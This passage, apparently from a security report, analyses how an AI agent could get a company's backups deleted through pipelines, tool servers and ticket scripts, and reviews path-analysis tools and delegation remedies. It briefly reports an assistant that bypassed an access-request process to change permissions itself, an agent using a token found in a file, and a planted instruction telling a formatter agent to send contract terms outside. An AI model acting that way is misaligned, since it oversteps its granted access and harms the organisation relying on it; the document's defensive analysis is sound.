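
There is little evidence about ticketing products in real companies. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an article about an earlier version of the survey by Bilal and colleagues, warns of a hostile instruction in a Jira ticket but does not report a real case. Scripts and staff act on requests in both Jira and ServiceNow, so the mechanism could apply to either, but neither the warning nor the Linear test shows how often it causes harm. Real cases could also be hard to recognise. If an agent's ticket led to a deletion, the backup system's log would show a service account or an employee, and an investigator who stopped there would probably attribute the deletion to a faulty script or a human mistake.

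## Finding the paths from an agent to the backups

Different teams usually run the build system, the tool servers and the ticket scripts, so one person rarely knows every step by which an agent could get a backup deleted. Path analysis puts those steps in one graph and searches it. Security testers have used the method for years to work out how far an intruder could get, and free software now applies it to AWS and GitHub. That software leaves out several systems that matter for backups, so a reviewer has to add them by hand.

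### Nodes, edges and paths

In an attack-path graph, the nodes are accounts, roles, machines, programs and data. An edge is a one-way link from one node to another, and it usually means that whoever controls the first can use or affect the second. A path is a chain of edges. Following every edge outward from the agent gives the same result as the fixed-point calculation of its reach.

*Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes a typical path. A build identity in a development account can change a small program that runs under a role with more permissions. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can change production. The build identity can therefore reach production even though no single policy gives it that access.

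A path search depends on the graph having the right edges, and *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) explains when to draw one. Robbins co-created BloodHound, SpecterOps' path-finding software, whose first version covered only the users, groups and computers in a Windows network. An edge has to point in the direction that access flows. Members of a group get the group's permissions, so the edge runs from the user to the group. An edge from the group to the user would suggest that the group controls its members. An edge also represents the outcome of an access decision, so the graph needs no separate node for the rule behind it.

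Some edges are real but don't help anyone get further along a path. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* calls an edge traversable if the first node can take enough control of the second to use the second's own edges. The path search follows only traversable edges. BloodHound keeps the others for reference, and Robbins compares them to closed roads on a map.

A simple path search also treats every edge as sufficient by itself, but some actions require two permissions. In a Windows network, for example, an account needs two replication permissions to copy the directory's password data. BloodHound finds such combinations before it searches for paths, and adds one traversable edge for each.

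### Larkfield's five paths

Larkfield's reviewer starts with the agent's own permissions and finds no right to delete anything. An identity-only analysis would end there. To build the graph, the reviewer looks at each system the agent can start and checks what that system can do.

The first edges follow the deployment workflow from the agent to the runner, then to the deployment role. Edges from the deployment role lead to the production snapshots, the encryption key and the vault-administrator role, and another edge connects the vault-administrator role to the copies in the vault. Two more edges run from the agent to the tool server and to the ticket automation. The owners of these two systems tell the reviewer that both can delete snapshots. The database team gave the tool server a cloud role so that it could take a snapshot before a risky change and delete it afterwards. The ticket automation's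 script for retiring a database also deletes that database's snapshots.

The graph now has nine nodes and ten edges, with five paths to three targets:

| Path from the agent | Target |
|---|---|
| Runner → deployment role | Production snapshots |
| Runner → deployment role | Encryption key |
| Runner → deployment role → vault-administrator role | Backup copies in the vault |
| Tool server | Production snapshots |
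| Ticket automation | Production snapshots |

The reviewer can check the count without listing the paths. Let N(v) be the number of paths from node v to any target, with N = 1 for each target. For every other node, N(v) is the sum of N(w) over all nodes w to which v has an edge. The deployment role has edges to the snapshots, the key and the vault-administrator role, so its N is 3. The runner's N is also 3. The tool server and the ticket automation each have an N of 1. Adding the values for the runner, the tool server and the ticket automation gives the agent an N of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

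The agent needs only the paths to the snapshots and the key to leave Larkfield with nothing to restore from, because nobody can decrypt the copies in the vault without the key. The reviewer can record this dependence by adding an edge from the key to the copies. That edge would bring the total to six paths without requiring any further action from the agent.

The number of paths doesn't measure the danger. If the platform team added a second workflow that used the same deployment role, the count would rise from five to eight, but the same three targets would be at risk.

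A reviewer can search forward from the agent or backward from the backups. The forward search reaches the runner, the tool server and the ticket automation in one step, and the copies in the vault in four. It also finds effects that have nothing to do with backups. The backward search finds everyone who could cause the backups to be lost, including developers who can start the workflow. It is more efficient for a company with many agents because one search covers them all, but the reviewer has to start it from every kind of loss. A search that starts only from the permission to delete a recovery point would find just one of Larkfield's five paths.

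### How AWSHound decides whether to draw an edge

AWSHound, a free tool that SpecterOps released in August 2026, builds this kind of graph for one AWS account or for all of a company's accounts. It reads settings and changes nothing. According to SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), whether AWS permits a request depends on the identity, the action, the resource and the request context, which includes facts such as the caller's network address and whether the caller used a second login factor. AWS has a simulator for checking permissions, but each call covers one action by one identity in one account, which is impractical for a chain that crosses several accounts.

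AWSHound instead works out the answers offline from the policies it has collected. For an identity p, the actions that remain are:

Eff(p) = (A ∩ B ∩ O₁ ∩ … ∩ Oₙ) − D

A contains every action that the identity's own policies and its groups' policies allow. B is the permissions boundary, an upper limit that an administrator can set for one identity. If there is no boundary, B contains every action. O₁ to Oₙ are the organisation's limits at each level, from the whole organisation down to the account, and all of them must allow an action. D contains every action that any of these policies explicitly denies.

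Some resources also have policies of their own, and AWSHound combines these with the caller's permissions differently for each service:

| Request | Within one account | Between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a role | The caller's permissions and the role's trust policy must both allow it | Both must allow it |
| Use a storage bucket or a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on request) | Either is enough | Both must allow it |
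| Use a server or a CloudFormation stack | Only the caller's permissions count | AWSHound draws no edge |
| Use an encryption key | The key's own policy comes first and may defer to the caller's permissions; a separate grant can also allow it | AWSHound draws no edge |

Larkfield's edge from the deployment role to the vault-administrator role therefore depends on policies in two accounts. An explicit denial in either account would remove it.

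SpecterOps illustrates the permissions boundary with a role called `ci-deploy-role`. The role's policy lets it create Lambda functions, change their code and pass any role to a service. On its own, this policy would let the role create a function that runs as an administrator and put any code in it. But the role also has a boundary that allows the two Lambda actions and some logging, but not passing roles. Only the Lambda actions are in both documents, so AWSHound draws no edge for passing a role, even though neither document explicitly denies it. If an administrator later added that permission to the boundary, AWSHound would draw the edge on its next run.

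With the boundary in place, this role can still change the code of existing functions. If one of those functions already runs as an administrator, the role can use its access without having to pass it a role.

AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, and its path search follows the 36 that are traversable. One kind records that a role's trust policy names an identity. It isn't traversable, because the identity may still lack permission to assume the role. Another kind records that the trust policy names the identity and that the identity has this permission, so it is traversable. AWSHound also combines permissions that are dangerous together. If an identity can create a role, attach an administrator policy to it and then assume the role, the identity can take over the account. AWSHound draws this as one edge from the identity to the account and records on it which policy allowed each step.

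AWSHound took around 15 minutes to process more than 500 accounts in one organisation. It produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges, far too many for anyone to read.

SpecterOps also built a demonstration organisation with planted weaknesses. One path leads from an ordinary user in the development account, through staging and production, to the organisation's management account. Several steps have conditions, such as a required tag or an ID that the caller must supply, and each condition looks like a sensible restriction. AWSHound keeps these conditions on the edges so that a reviewer can see which ones must hold for the whole path to work.

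### Joining GitHub to the cloud

AWSHound can't show Larkfield's agent reaching the deployment role, because that path begins on GitHub. SpecterOps covers GitHub with a free collector called GitHound and a paid extension, which its *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes. The extension models users, teams, repositories, branches, workflows and secrets. It also accounts for exceptions to branch protection, since a rule that requires review doesn't stop someone who is allowed to bypass it.

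The most important edge here is `GH_CanAssumeIdentity`, which connects a repository, branch or environment to an AWS role or Azure identity that accepts its tokens. SpecterOps makes this edge traversable because an attacker who can run workflows there can obtain a token the cloud provider will accept. In Google's 2025 case, the attackers used the same kind of link to move from GitHub into AWS.

SpecterOps has also begun to add AI agents to the graph. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension for Microsoft's agent platforms. An employee may be allowed to use an agent that connects to other services with its builder's credentials, which is the confused-deputy arrangement with the agent as the deputy. The extension draws an "acts as" edge from the agent to its builder, so a search that starts from the employee continues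 with the builder's access. If the agent starts an automated flow that uses someone else's connection, the employee's identity may have no effect on the final access decision.

At Larkfield, the AWS and GitHub tools would supply fewer than half of the ten edges:

| Edge | Source |
|---|---|
| Agent → runner | GitHub extension, as the agent's access to the repository |
| Runner → deployment role | GitHub extension |
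| Deployment role → vault-administrator role | AWSHound |
| Deployment role → encryption key | AWSHound, as an edge the path search doesn't follow |
| Deployment role → snapshots | The reviewer |
| Vault-administrator role → backup copies | The reviewer |
| Agent → tool server → snapshots | The reviewer (two edges) |
| Agent → ticket automation → snapshots | The reviewer (two edges) |

With these tools alone, the search would get from the agent to the vault-administrator role but stop one step short of the copies, so it would find no complete path to any of the three targets. A reviewer who knew what that role was for would still see the danger, unless they looked only for paths ending at a backup.

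### PMapper and other searches

PMapper, an older tool that Erik Steringer wrote at the security company NCC Group, models AWS users and roles as a graph. According to NCC Group's *Principal Mapper (pmapper)*, PMapper determines whether an identity can perform an action by checking that identity and every other identity it can get access to. The tool originally relied on AWS's simulator. By version 1.1.0, announced in Steringer's *Tool Release* (2021), it evaluated policies on the user's own computer and took boundaries and organisation rules into account.

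PMapper is narrower than AWSHound, but its queries suit backups. A reviewer can search for the identities that can perform a named AWS action, so in principle PMapper can find those that can delete recovery points without having a node for the vault. The results should include the deployment role as well as the vault-administrator role. PMapper doesn't cover GitHub, so the reviewer would still have to find out who can start the workflow.

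Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, found large gaps in PMapper and similar tools. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and derived 219 patterns by which an identity can gain permissions. Of these, 149 involve delegation, where one identity gets a service to change another's permissions, for example by updating a CloudFormation stack. In their comparison, PMapper misses all delegation, code execution and credential takeover patterns. Steringer's release notes mention one kind of escalation through commands run on servers, though, so PMapper may cover some code execution. Hu and Khurshid's tool recalculates what an identity can do after each permission it uses, until it reaches the target permission or runs out of steps. They tested it on two real company configurations, both with paths of five or more steps, and report that it found escalations that every existing tool they tried had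 missed.

Most of these tools look for ways to gain privileges. *CloudLens* (2024) also searches for damage as a goal in itself. In one result, the search selects a compromised user, finds that the user has permission to delete a particular storage bucket, and ends with the deletion. A search for paths to backups needs this kind of goal because an agent can delete a snapshot without becoming an administrator.

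### Paths that aren't real

Some conditions depend on facts that don't exist until someone makes a request, such as the caller's network address. AWSHound can't evaluate these conditions offline, so it treats them as unknown. It keeps permissions it can't rule out and ignores denials it can't confirm. If Larkfield denied deletions to every session that didn't come from the production environment, AWSHound's graph would probably still show the path for all of those sessions, even if the denial worked.

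BloodHound's older model of Windows networks makes other simplifications. Robbins explains that it omits firewalls because the data is hard to collect, and explicit denials because SpecterOps rarely saw any in hundreds of companies. Robbins wants such choices to rest on careful study of real networks. What SpecterOps saw in Windows networks may not apply to AWS, where denials are a standard way to protect backups.

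Longer paths are more likely to contain an error. If each edge has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a path of three edges has about a 73% chance of being correct, and a path of eight edges about 43%.

A search can find a path that the agent can't use, even when every edge is correct. If the runner for Larkfield's test-refresh workflow holds the deployment role, the search would find a path from the agent through the runner to the encryption key, although the agent can't use that workflow to delete a key. The search assumes that whoever can start a program can also use everything the program has access to. That is reasonable for an intruder who has taken over the program, but often wrong for an agent that can only start it.

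The reviewer can avoid this error by making each job a separate node, with edges only to what the agent can affect through that job. The refresh job then leads only to the test database, and only a job whose code or configuration the agent can change leads to the deployment role. In Larkfield's case, if the deployment workflow accepts only a database name and never touches keys, the path to the key exists only if the agent can also change the files the workflow applies.

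### Paths the graph leaves out

AWSHound has nine collectors, each gathering data from one AWS service or group of services. None covers RDS databases, disk snapshots or backup vaults. SpecterOps' paid AWS extension didn't cover RDS either when it launched in July 2026, though SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists it among the planned additions. AWSHound's support for CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, was also still only planned in August. If Larkfield ran its deployments on CodeBuild instead of GitHub, AWSHound would miss both the runner and its link to the deployment role.

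AWSHound treats encryption keys as end points, so its path search doesn't follow any edge to a key. SpecterOps reasons that decrypting something gives an intruder data but no new identity. This suits tracing an intruder's movements, but not finding ways that backups could be lost. The main key edges that SpecterOps lists cover decrypting with a key, changing its policy and granting its use. A reviewer has to look these edges up separately, then add the permission to delete the key and the link to the backups it protects. AWSHound also treats a key as inaccessible to everyone if it couldn't read the key's policy, which is the opposite of how it treats unknown conditions.

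SpecterOps is similarly cautious with Microsoft's agents. Shamir writes that the extension draws an "acts as" edge only after confirming which credentials the agent uses, and omits several other relationships until SpecterOps can collect them reliably. This avoids false alarms, but an edge may be missing only because nobody has checked for that relationship.

SpecterOps' definition of a traversable edge leaves out some paths to the backups. An agent that fills in a database's name on a ticket doesn't control the ticket script and can't use the script's account for anything else, so under this definition no traversable edge connects the agent to the script. The agent can still get the database's snapshots deleted. Hu and Khurshid's search also misses such paths, because it looks for ways that an identity could obtain a permission, and Larkfield's agent never obtains one.

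A scan's result also depends on when it is run. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied a large Azure customer and found that accounts used by programs can return repeatedly to the same sets of permissions. Some of the escalation patterns were not visible in any single snapshot of the rules. If Larkfield gives its deployment role extra permissions for a migration each month and removes them afterwards, a scan between migrations will show a safe configuration.

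### Adding edges by hand

BloodHound accepts nodes and edges from any system through its OpenGraph feature, and SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* lists projects that use it. AtlassianHound collects data on who has access to Jira, a ticketing product, and AnsibleHound covers servers that run the automation tool Ansible. SpecterOps hasn't reviewed these projects' code for security or accuracy. The reviewer also needs to know what a script does when a Jira ticket arrives, not just who can open one.

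Another project in the library, SecretHound, deals with found credentials. Crandell wrote SecretHound after a security test in which the team used a stolen GitHub token to list passwords and keys that GitHub had detected in a company's code (*Taming the Attack Graph*, 2025). It turns the results of scans like GitHub's into edges that mean "contains credentials for". The PocketOS agent found a token in a file, which is the kind of link this edge represents. No deputy was involved in that case, but a path search can find a route to the backups without distinguishing found credentials from deputies.

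Robbins gives some rules for systems that no collector covers. Each node needs a unique, permanent identifier, because two systems may use the same display name for different things. New kinds of edge need names that BloodHound doesn't already use. The edges also have to connect into longer paths, so it is better for Larkfield's reviewer to draw one edge from the agent to the ticket script and another from the script to the snapshots. If the reviewer drew a single edge from the agent to the snapshots and labeled it "through tickets", a search would miss everyone else who can open the same ticket.

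The reviewer should also record on each edge what the requester can control, which values the deputy accepts, whether a person has to approve the request, and who confirmed these details and when. For the tool server, the reviewer should read its code or configuration to see whether it will delete any snapshot or only those it created. If it deletes only its own, the path leads to a few temporary snapshots and poses little danger to Larkfield's backups.

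The reviewer can confirm the edge from the ticket script to the snapshots by searching AWS's activity log for snapshot deletions by the script's account and comparing their times with those of "retire database" tickets. If deletions regularly follow such tickets within a minute, the edge is almost certainly real. The log can also help with a role that trusts too many repositories, since it records which repository used the role, as trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* points out.

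The absence of a log entry is much weaker evidence, because the script may be able to delete snapshots even if nobody has filed the right ticket yet. The dangerous paths are often unused. If the log has no entry, the reviewer can file a ticket for a worthless database in a test account and see whether the script deletes its snapshots.

Logs also expire, so a company that wants to check a job it runs once a year has to save the logs itself. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) collected records from 25,014 workflows in which GitHub starts a coding agent, partly because GitHub doesn't keep logs indefinitely and a workflow's definition describes only what its author intended. The dataset has records of about 4.1 million runs but only about 563,000 non-empty log archives.

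### How common hidden paths are

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many companies have a path through which an agent could delete their backups. The available figures measure parts of such paths.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories for workflows that use coding agents and found 9,265 in the latest versions of 4,598 repositories, or about 2.3%. Repositories less than a year old were about three times as likely as older ones to have had such a workflow at some point. Among the 9,265 workflows, 85% of those that start when someone opens an issue or writes a comment restrict who can trigger the agent, but only 19% explicitly declare what its GitHub token may do. Workflows started by hand, the kind Larkfield's agent starts, show the opposite pattern, with fewer restrictions on who may start them. The study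 covers agents that work inside a runner rather than agents that start one, and it didn't measure whether the runners could get cloud credentials.

Weaknesses on the cloud side are easier to find. Gebala's *The GitHub Actions OIDC Mistake That Backdoors Your AWS* reports that Datadog researchers found more than 500 AWS roles that any GitHub repository could assume. This shows that the mistake happens, but not how common it is, because we don't know how many roles they examined. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* says that 18% of organisations have roles that AWS's AI services can assume and that carry seriously excessive permissions, and that 53% let outside accounts assume such permissions. Tenable has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells cloud security products, and the excessive permissions may not include deleting backups.

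SpecterOps' 95% figure for paths from ordinary staff accounts to the most powerful systems comes closest to measuring whole paths, though its customers may differ from other companies. An agent with the same access as one of those employees would have the same path, but one with narrower access might not, and a company would have to draw the edges for that agent to find out.

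## Closing the paths

Once a reviewer has mapped the links in these paths, the company has to decide which ones to remove. Someone wanted each link, so removing any of them stops some work. The company can make pipelines and tools check the requester's permissions as well as their own, or it can have requesters pass along a permission limited to one action on one object. It can also bar pipelines and tools from deleting backups altogether.

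### Carrying the requester's identity

If each step carries the requester's identity, a service can demand two permissions and carry out an action only if it belongs to both sets:

Priv(requester) ∩ Priv(deputy)

Under this rule Hardy's compiler could not have overwritten the billing file.

Some of Amazon's services already follow the rule. In an example from AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), a role called `data-reader` requests an encrypted file from the storage service S3. S3 checks that the role may read the file, then sends the key service a request to decrypt it on the role's behalf. The key service also checks the role, and the download fails if the role may not use the key.

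When a CloudFormation stack has no service role, AWS uses the caller's permissions, so Larkfield's agent couldn't delete a backup plan through the stack. The drawback is that the agent also couldn't enlarge a database unless the platform team gave it that permission, and it could then make the change directly, without CloudFormation.

A condition called `aws:CalledVia` is a partial solution. An AWS sample policy uses it to let a user read a file when the query service Athena makes the request for them. Larkfield could likewise let its agent modify databases only through CloudFormation. But the condition doesn't limit which changes the agent can make, so the agent could still ask CloudFormation to set backup retention to zero.

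### A worked token exchange

Forward access sessions work only between AWS services. For its database tool server, Larkfield could use a published internet standard, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out. Suppose an engineer called Dana asks the agent to remove a temporary table, `import_0412`:

1. Dana signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies Dana.
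2. The agent sends this token to Larkfield's authorization server as the `subject_token`, with its own token as the `actor_token`. It names the tool server as the target and asks for a limited scope, such as dropping temporary tables.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. A claim in Dana's token, `may_act`, can name the agents that may.
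4. The authorization server returns a new token for the tool server. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
5. The tool server exchanges that token for another one, which works at the database.

| Claim | Token for the tool server | Token for the database |
|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient (`aud`) | Tool server | Database |
| Subject (`sub`) | Dana | Dana |
| Current actor (`act`) | Agent | Tool server |
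| Earlier actor (nested `act`) | None | Agent |

*AI Identity* (2026) calls these "on-behalf-of tokens" because they separately name the user and the program acting for the user. Without the actor token, the agent could only impersonate Dana, and the database couldn't distinguish its requests from Dana's own. The exchange is easy to get wrong. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common mistake is to check that the user's original token names the gateway, rather than the agent, as its recipient.

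Jones and colleagues require a service that receives the second token to base its decision only on the main claims and the current actor, with earlier actors listed just for information. The database can therefore check Dana's permissions and the tool server's, but the standard doesn't let it refuse a request because an agent started the chain. If Dana may drop any table, the authorization server has to limit the agent through the scope it puts in the token.

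*Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the rights passed along it, and that token exchange doesn't require anyone to reduce those rights at each step. An ordinary token also can't specify that its holder may do either of two things but not both. An agent might have good reasons to drop a table one day and delete a snapshot on another, but a company wouldn't want it to drop a table and then delete the snapshot that could restore it.

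### Jobs that start after the requester has gone

Queues and scheduled jobs tend to lose the requester's identity. When Larkfield's agent opens a ticket, the ticketing system may queue it until a script is free. The ticket holds form fields but usually no token, and a 60-second token would have expired by the time the script ran, so the script uses its own service account. A nightly job may run without any request, in which case there is no requester to identify.

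*AI Identity* observes that agents often act long after any human interaction, which pushes developers toward replaying the user's token or issuing broad, permanent keys. Jones and colleagues allow for a refresh token when the user is absent, but the queue then holds a longer-lived credential. The authorization server could instead send a prompt to the user's phone when the job is ready to run. This works better for a rare deletion than for a job that runs at 3 a.m. every night.

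Even a live chain of agents can lose the requester's identity. *A2ABreak* (2026) reports that in A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to one another, each agent knows only its immediate caller. If the third agent in a chain needs authorization, the user receives a request that appears to come from the first. Dana could approve a deletion without learning which agent requested it.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that keeps the user's identity, the program's identity and the authorization context together through a whole chain of internal calls, including chains that begin inside the company. The proposal and its deployment guide, *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice* (Raut, 2026), are still drafts. The proposal also covers only a single trusted domain. Larkfield's deployment path runs from GitHub to AWS, so the company would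 still need a way to carry the requester's identity between them.

### Passing on a narrow right

A requester can pass along a right to perform one specific action on one specific object, much like Hardy's capability. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, uses an incident from testing to explain why this is needed. An assistant was supposed to file requests for access to dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself.

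In Vuppala's design, the user's confirmation creates a record of the agent, the account, the dashboard and a single permitted action. The record can be used only once and expires if unused. A separate service holds the credential for changing access, and it takes the details from the approved record instead of from the agent. At Larkfield, such a record might let the agent have `import_0412` dropped once. If the agent then misread its list and asked to drop `orders_backup_1204`, the tool server would refuse.

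The right must also stay narrow when one agent hands it to another. *DelegateGuard* represents a right as a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the kinds of data the holder may carry, O the permitted operations, S the permitted destinations, d the number of further handovers allowed, and r a flag showing whether the grant has been revoked. A holder can create a child grant only if its purpose falls within the parent's, its L, O and S are subsets of the parent's, and its d is lower. A monitor outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant.

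In the paper's example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract asks a second agent to format the summary. The formatter is allowed to transform text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the formatter to send the terms to an outside address, but the monitor blocks this because the address isn't one of the formatter's permitted destinations. The formatter can't bypass the restriction by creating a third agent with broader permissions.

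In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. This helps with queues, where a worker may start a task after somebody has cancelled it. In five tests of that situation, DelegateGuard blocked the worker every time, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let it through every time.

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in its basic test, but each attack involved a request outside the grant, so any correct monitor would have blocked them too. In a harder test, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, conversed over several turns and retried after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine. All 45 runs without an attack completed their task. The nine leaks occurred through code-review comments, which the agents were allowed to post as part of the task and outsiders could read. *DelegateGuard* proves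 that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content of what it permits.

The same limit applies to deletion. If Dana confirms the wrong snapshot, the monitor will allow the deletion. A careless grant is worse. When the researchers added one outside address for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded, although the monitor was unchanged. The monitor also controls only the calls that pass through it. The prototype governs where data may go, so Larkfield would have to rewrite the grants in terms of databases and snapshots.

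A simpler option on AWS is to attach a policy to each temporary session. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, such a policy can limit what the underlying identity may do but can't add permissions. Larkfield could start each session of the deployment role with a policy that allows access to only one database. A service outside the agent's control would have to start these sessions, because an agent that can edit the workflow could leave the policy out.

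### The continuity rule

Gallo turns the idea of shrinking rights into a rule for any chain of programs. Each step i has an authority context Cᵢ, which is the set of privileges available to it. The next step is valid only if evidence shows that step i caused it and its own context is no larger:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Therefore Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀, so no step can use a privilege that was missing at the start or that an earlier step dropped.

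Suppose the platform team entitles Larkfield's agent to have a test database, `parcels_test`, retired. C₀ contains retiring that database and deleting its snapshots. The agent files a ticket, and the ticket script starts the deployment workflow, passing on only the retirement. The runner is then allowed to delete the database but not its snapshots, even though the deployment role has permission to delete both. If the ticket had named the production database, the script could not validly have acted on it.

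C₀ contains what the requester may cause, so the agent doesn't need its own permission to delete databases, as it would with forward access sessions. The rule also works for queues, because the next program doesn't have to exist when the request is made. The ticketing system can issue the right at that time, and a worker that starts an hour later must show that its work continues that ticket.

Gallo requires a link to the particular request because repeating the agent's name at each step would not be enough. The agent might file two tickets on the same day, only one of which permits a deletion, and its name would be on both. However, the paper presents a mathematical model and leaves open how to build the evidence for that link, what revocation does to rights already issued, and how to treat chains that split or merge.

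### Taking deletion away from the deputies

The remaining remedy is for the company to remove permission to delete backups from every runner, tool server and script, and give it to an identity that only people can use. This works without any information about who requested a deletion. The backup service still deletes expired copies, so only early deletion needs a person.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, include a similar ban in a proposal they haven't yet tested. An agent could borrow extra permissions for a limited time, at a cost that rises with their power. The organisation's security team would also set a ceiling on those permissions, which could forbid an operation such as deleting a repository, whatever the agent offered to pay. At Larkfield the ceiling would also have to apply to the deputies, because they carry out the deletions.

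A ban also avoids a tradeoff in where to put a check. Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has the most information about the task but is the easiest to bypass. A check at the resource is hard to bypass but often has information only about who holds the credential, which is all a ban needs. For deletions, Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh approval from the owner each time, which is less strict than a ban.

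To keep automation out, the new identity's trust policy must reject the runner's token, every service account and every role that these can assume. Agents also run under people's logins, as Kiro did at Amazon, so signing in should require something the agent can't produce. Vuppala suggests a tap on a passkey or a biometric check. The reviewer can test the result by searching backward from the identity, which should lead only to people.

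### What frameworks and standards provide

Two comparisons suggest that a company can't buy a complete version of either identity propagation or narrow rights. *Delegation Without Trust* considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, planted text that pushes an agent beyond its task, and a sub-agent controlled by an attacker. From these it derives eight requirements, including a record that leads back to a person, rights that can only shrink, credentials tied to one program, quick revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

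The researchers ran a scripted agent in the framework LangGraph, inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP authorization rules. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several more, but had no way to narrow the rights passed from one agent to another. These ratings involve judgement, and the paper's two ratings of MCP differ on key rotation, revocation and audit.

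None of the nine standards it examined met all eight requirements either. Token exchange records who delegated to whom but only partly narrows the rights. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens narrow rights well, because a holder can add restrictions that nobody can later remove, but they do little to help with key rotation.

The researchers then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that combines several of these methods. It blocked all four threats and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with 8,100 when it held an unrestricted token. The gap follows from the design, because the broker limits each sub-agent to its task. The test also counts each pairing of a tool and a resource as one action, so starting a deployment workflow would presumably count as one, however much the runner could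 delete afterwards. The researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model, and their employer, VotalAI, sells a product of this type.

Surapani and colleagues screened about 180 publications, kept 89, and compared ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements they had defined themselves. Two of them independently rated all 70 pairings of mechanism family and requirement, disagreed on nine, and settled those by discussion. They gave the top rating only to capabilities for reducing rights and to sandboxes for blocking actions on the host machine, each within a narrow scope. No family did more than partly limit what an agent can achieve by combining permitted actions.

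Surapani and colleagues also rated three complete arrangements: an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's managed agent service Bedrock Agents, and a hypothetical workflow between two companies using A2A. None of them narrows rights from one step to the next. On Bedrock, for example, one agent calls another with its role's permissions rather than a smaller set derived from the user's request. The ratings are based on documentation and published designs, so they don't show how often real systems fail. Still, MCP lacks this narrowing in both comparisons, and that is the most important gap for a chain of deputies.

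### Which edges to cut at Larkfield

Larkfield could close all five paths by requiring that the agent itself have permission for every step, since it isn't allowed to delete anything. That would also block every deployment and table cleanup the agent legitimately starts. Narrow rights would preserve this work, but the platform team, the database team and the service desk would each have to rebuild a system. Larkfield can cut edges in the paths much sooner, mostly by changing access rules in AWS.

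| What Larkfield cuts | What the agent can still have destroyed | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment role → vault-administrator role | Snapshots and the key, and therefore the copies | Setting up a database and its vault settings in one run |
| The same, and deployment role → key | Snapshots | Retiring old keys through a deployment |
| Both of these, and the three edges into the snapshots | None of the three targets | Automatic cleanup of snapshots |
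| The agent's three triggers | None of the three targets | Everything the agent does except reading logs |

Larkfield has to remove both the edge to the vault-administrator role and the edge to the copies' key. If it removes only the first, the deployment role can still make the copies unusable by destroying their key. The deployment role must also lose its permission to rewrite the key's policy, not just its permission to delete the key, because it could otherwise rewrite the policy to let itself delete the key again.

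Alternatively, Larkfield could encrypt the copies with a separate key kept in the backup account. The deployment role could then keep managing the production key. Existing copies would still depend on the old key, so the platform team would have to protect it until the last of those copies expired.

To protect the snapshots, Larkfield would also have to cut the three edges that lead to them. The tool server has the strongest reason to keep some delete access, since it makes temporary snapshots that somebody must remove. Larkfield could let it delete only snapshots with a certain tag, as long as it can't add that tag to other snapshots. The ticket script could leave a retired database's snapshots for a person to delete later.

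Three cuts would be enough to close every path, but the five cuts are the better choice because they preserve nearly all of the work that three would stop. Three is the minimum because the agent reaches the snapshots by three routes that share no edge. Removing the agent's three triggers would close these routes, but the agent could then no longer start a deployment, clean up a table or open a ticket. Another set of three would cut the runner off from the deployment role and the other two deputies off from the snapshots, which would stop deployments for the whole company.

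If Larkfield can't make all five changes at once, it should protect the copies before the snapshots. The company can recover without its snapshots, though more slowly, as long as it can decrypt the copies. A retention lock on the vault would add protection against any path the reviewer has missed.

Some risk remains after the fifth cut. The deployment role needs permission to modify databases, so it could still delete their automated backups by setting retention to zero. Larkfield should therefore use manual snapshots for quick repairs. A deployment could also stop new copies from reaching the vault. Preventing that would require removing the backup plan from the production files, but an alarm in the backup account can at least report a missing copy the next day.

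### Cost, emergencies and later changes

Each check takes only microseconds, one or two for DelegateGuard and about 2.6 for the broker in *Delegation Without Trust*. Most of the money and staff time goes into running an identity service, changing every system that must read the new tokens, and keeping the grants accurate. That is a good reason for a company of Larkfield's size to begin with the cuts. The cuts also take money and staff time to maintain, for example to store snapshots that scripts no longer delete and to review them.

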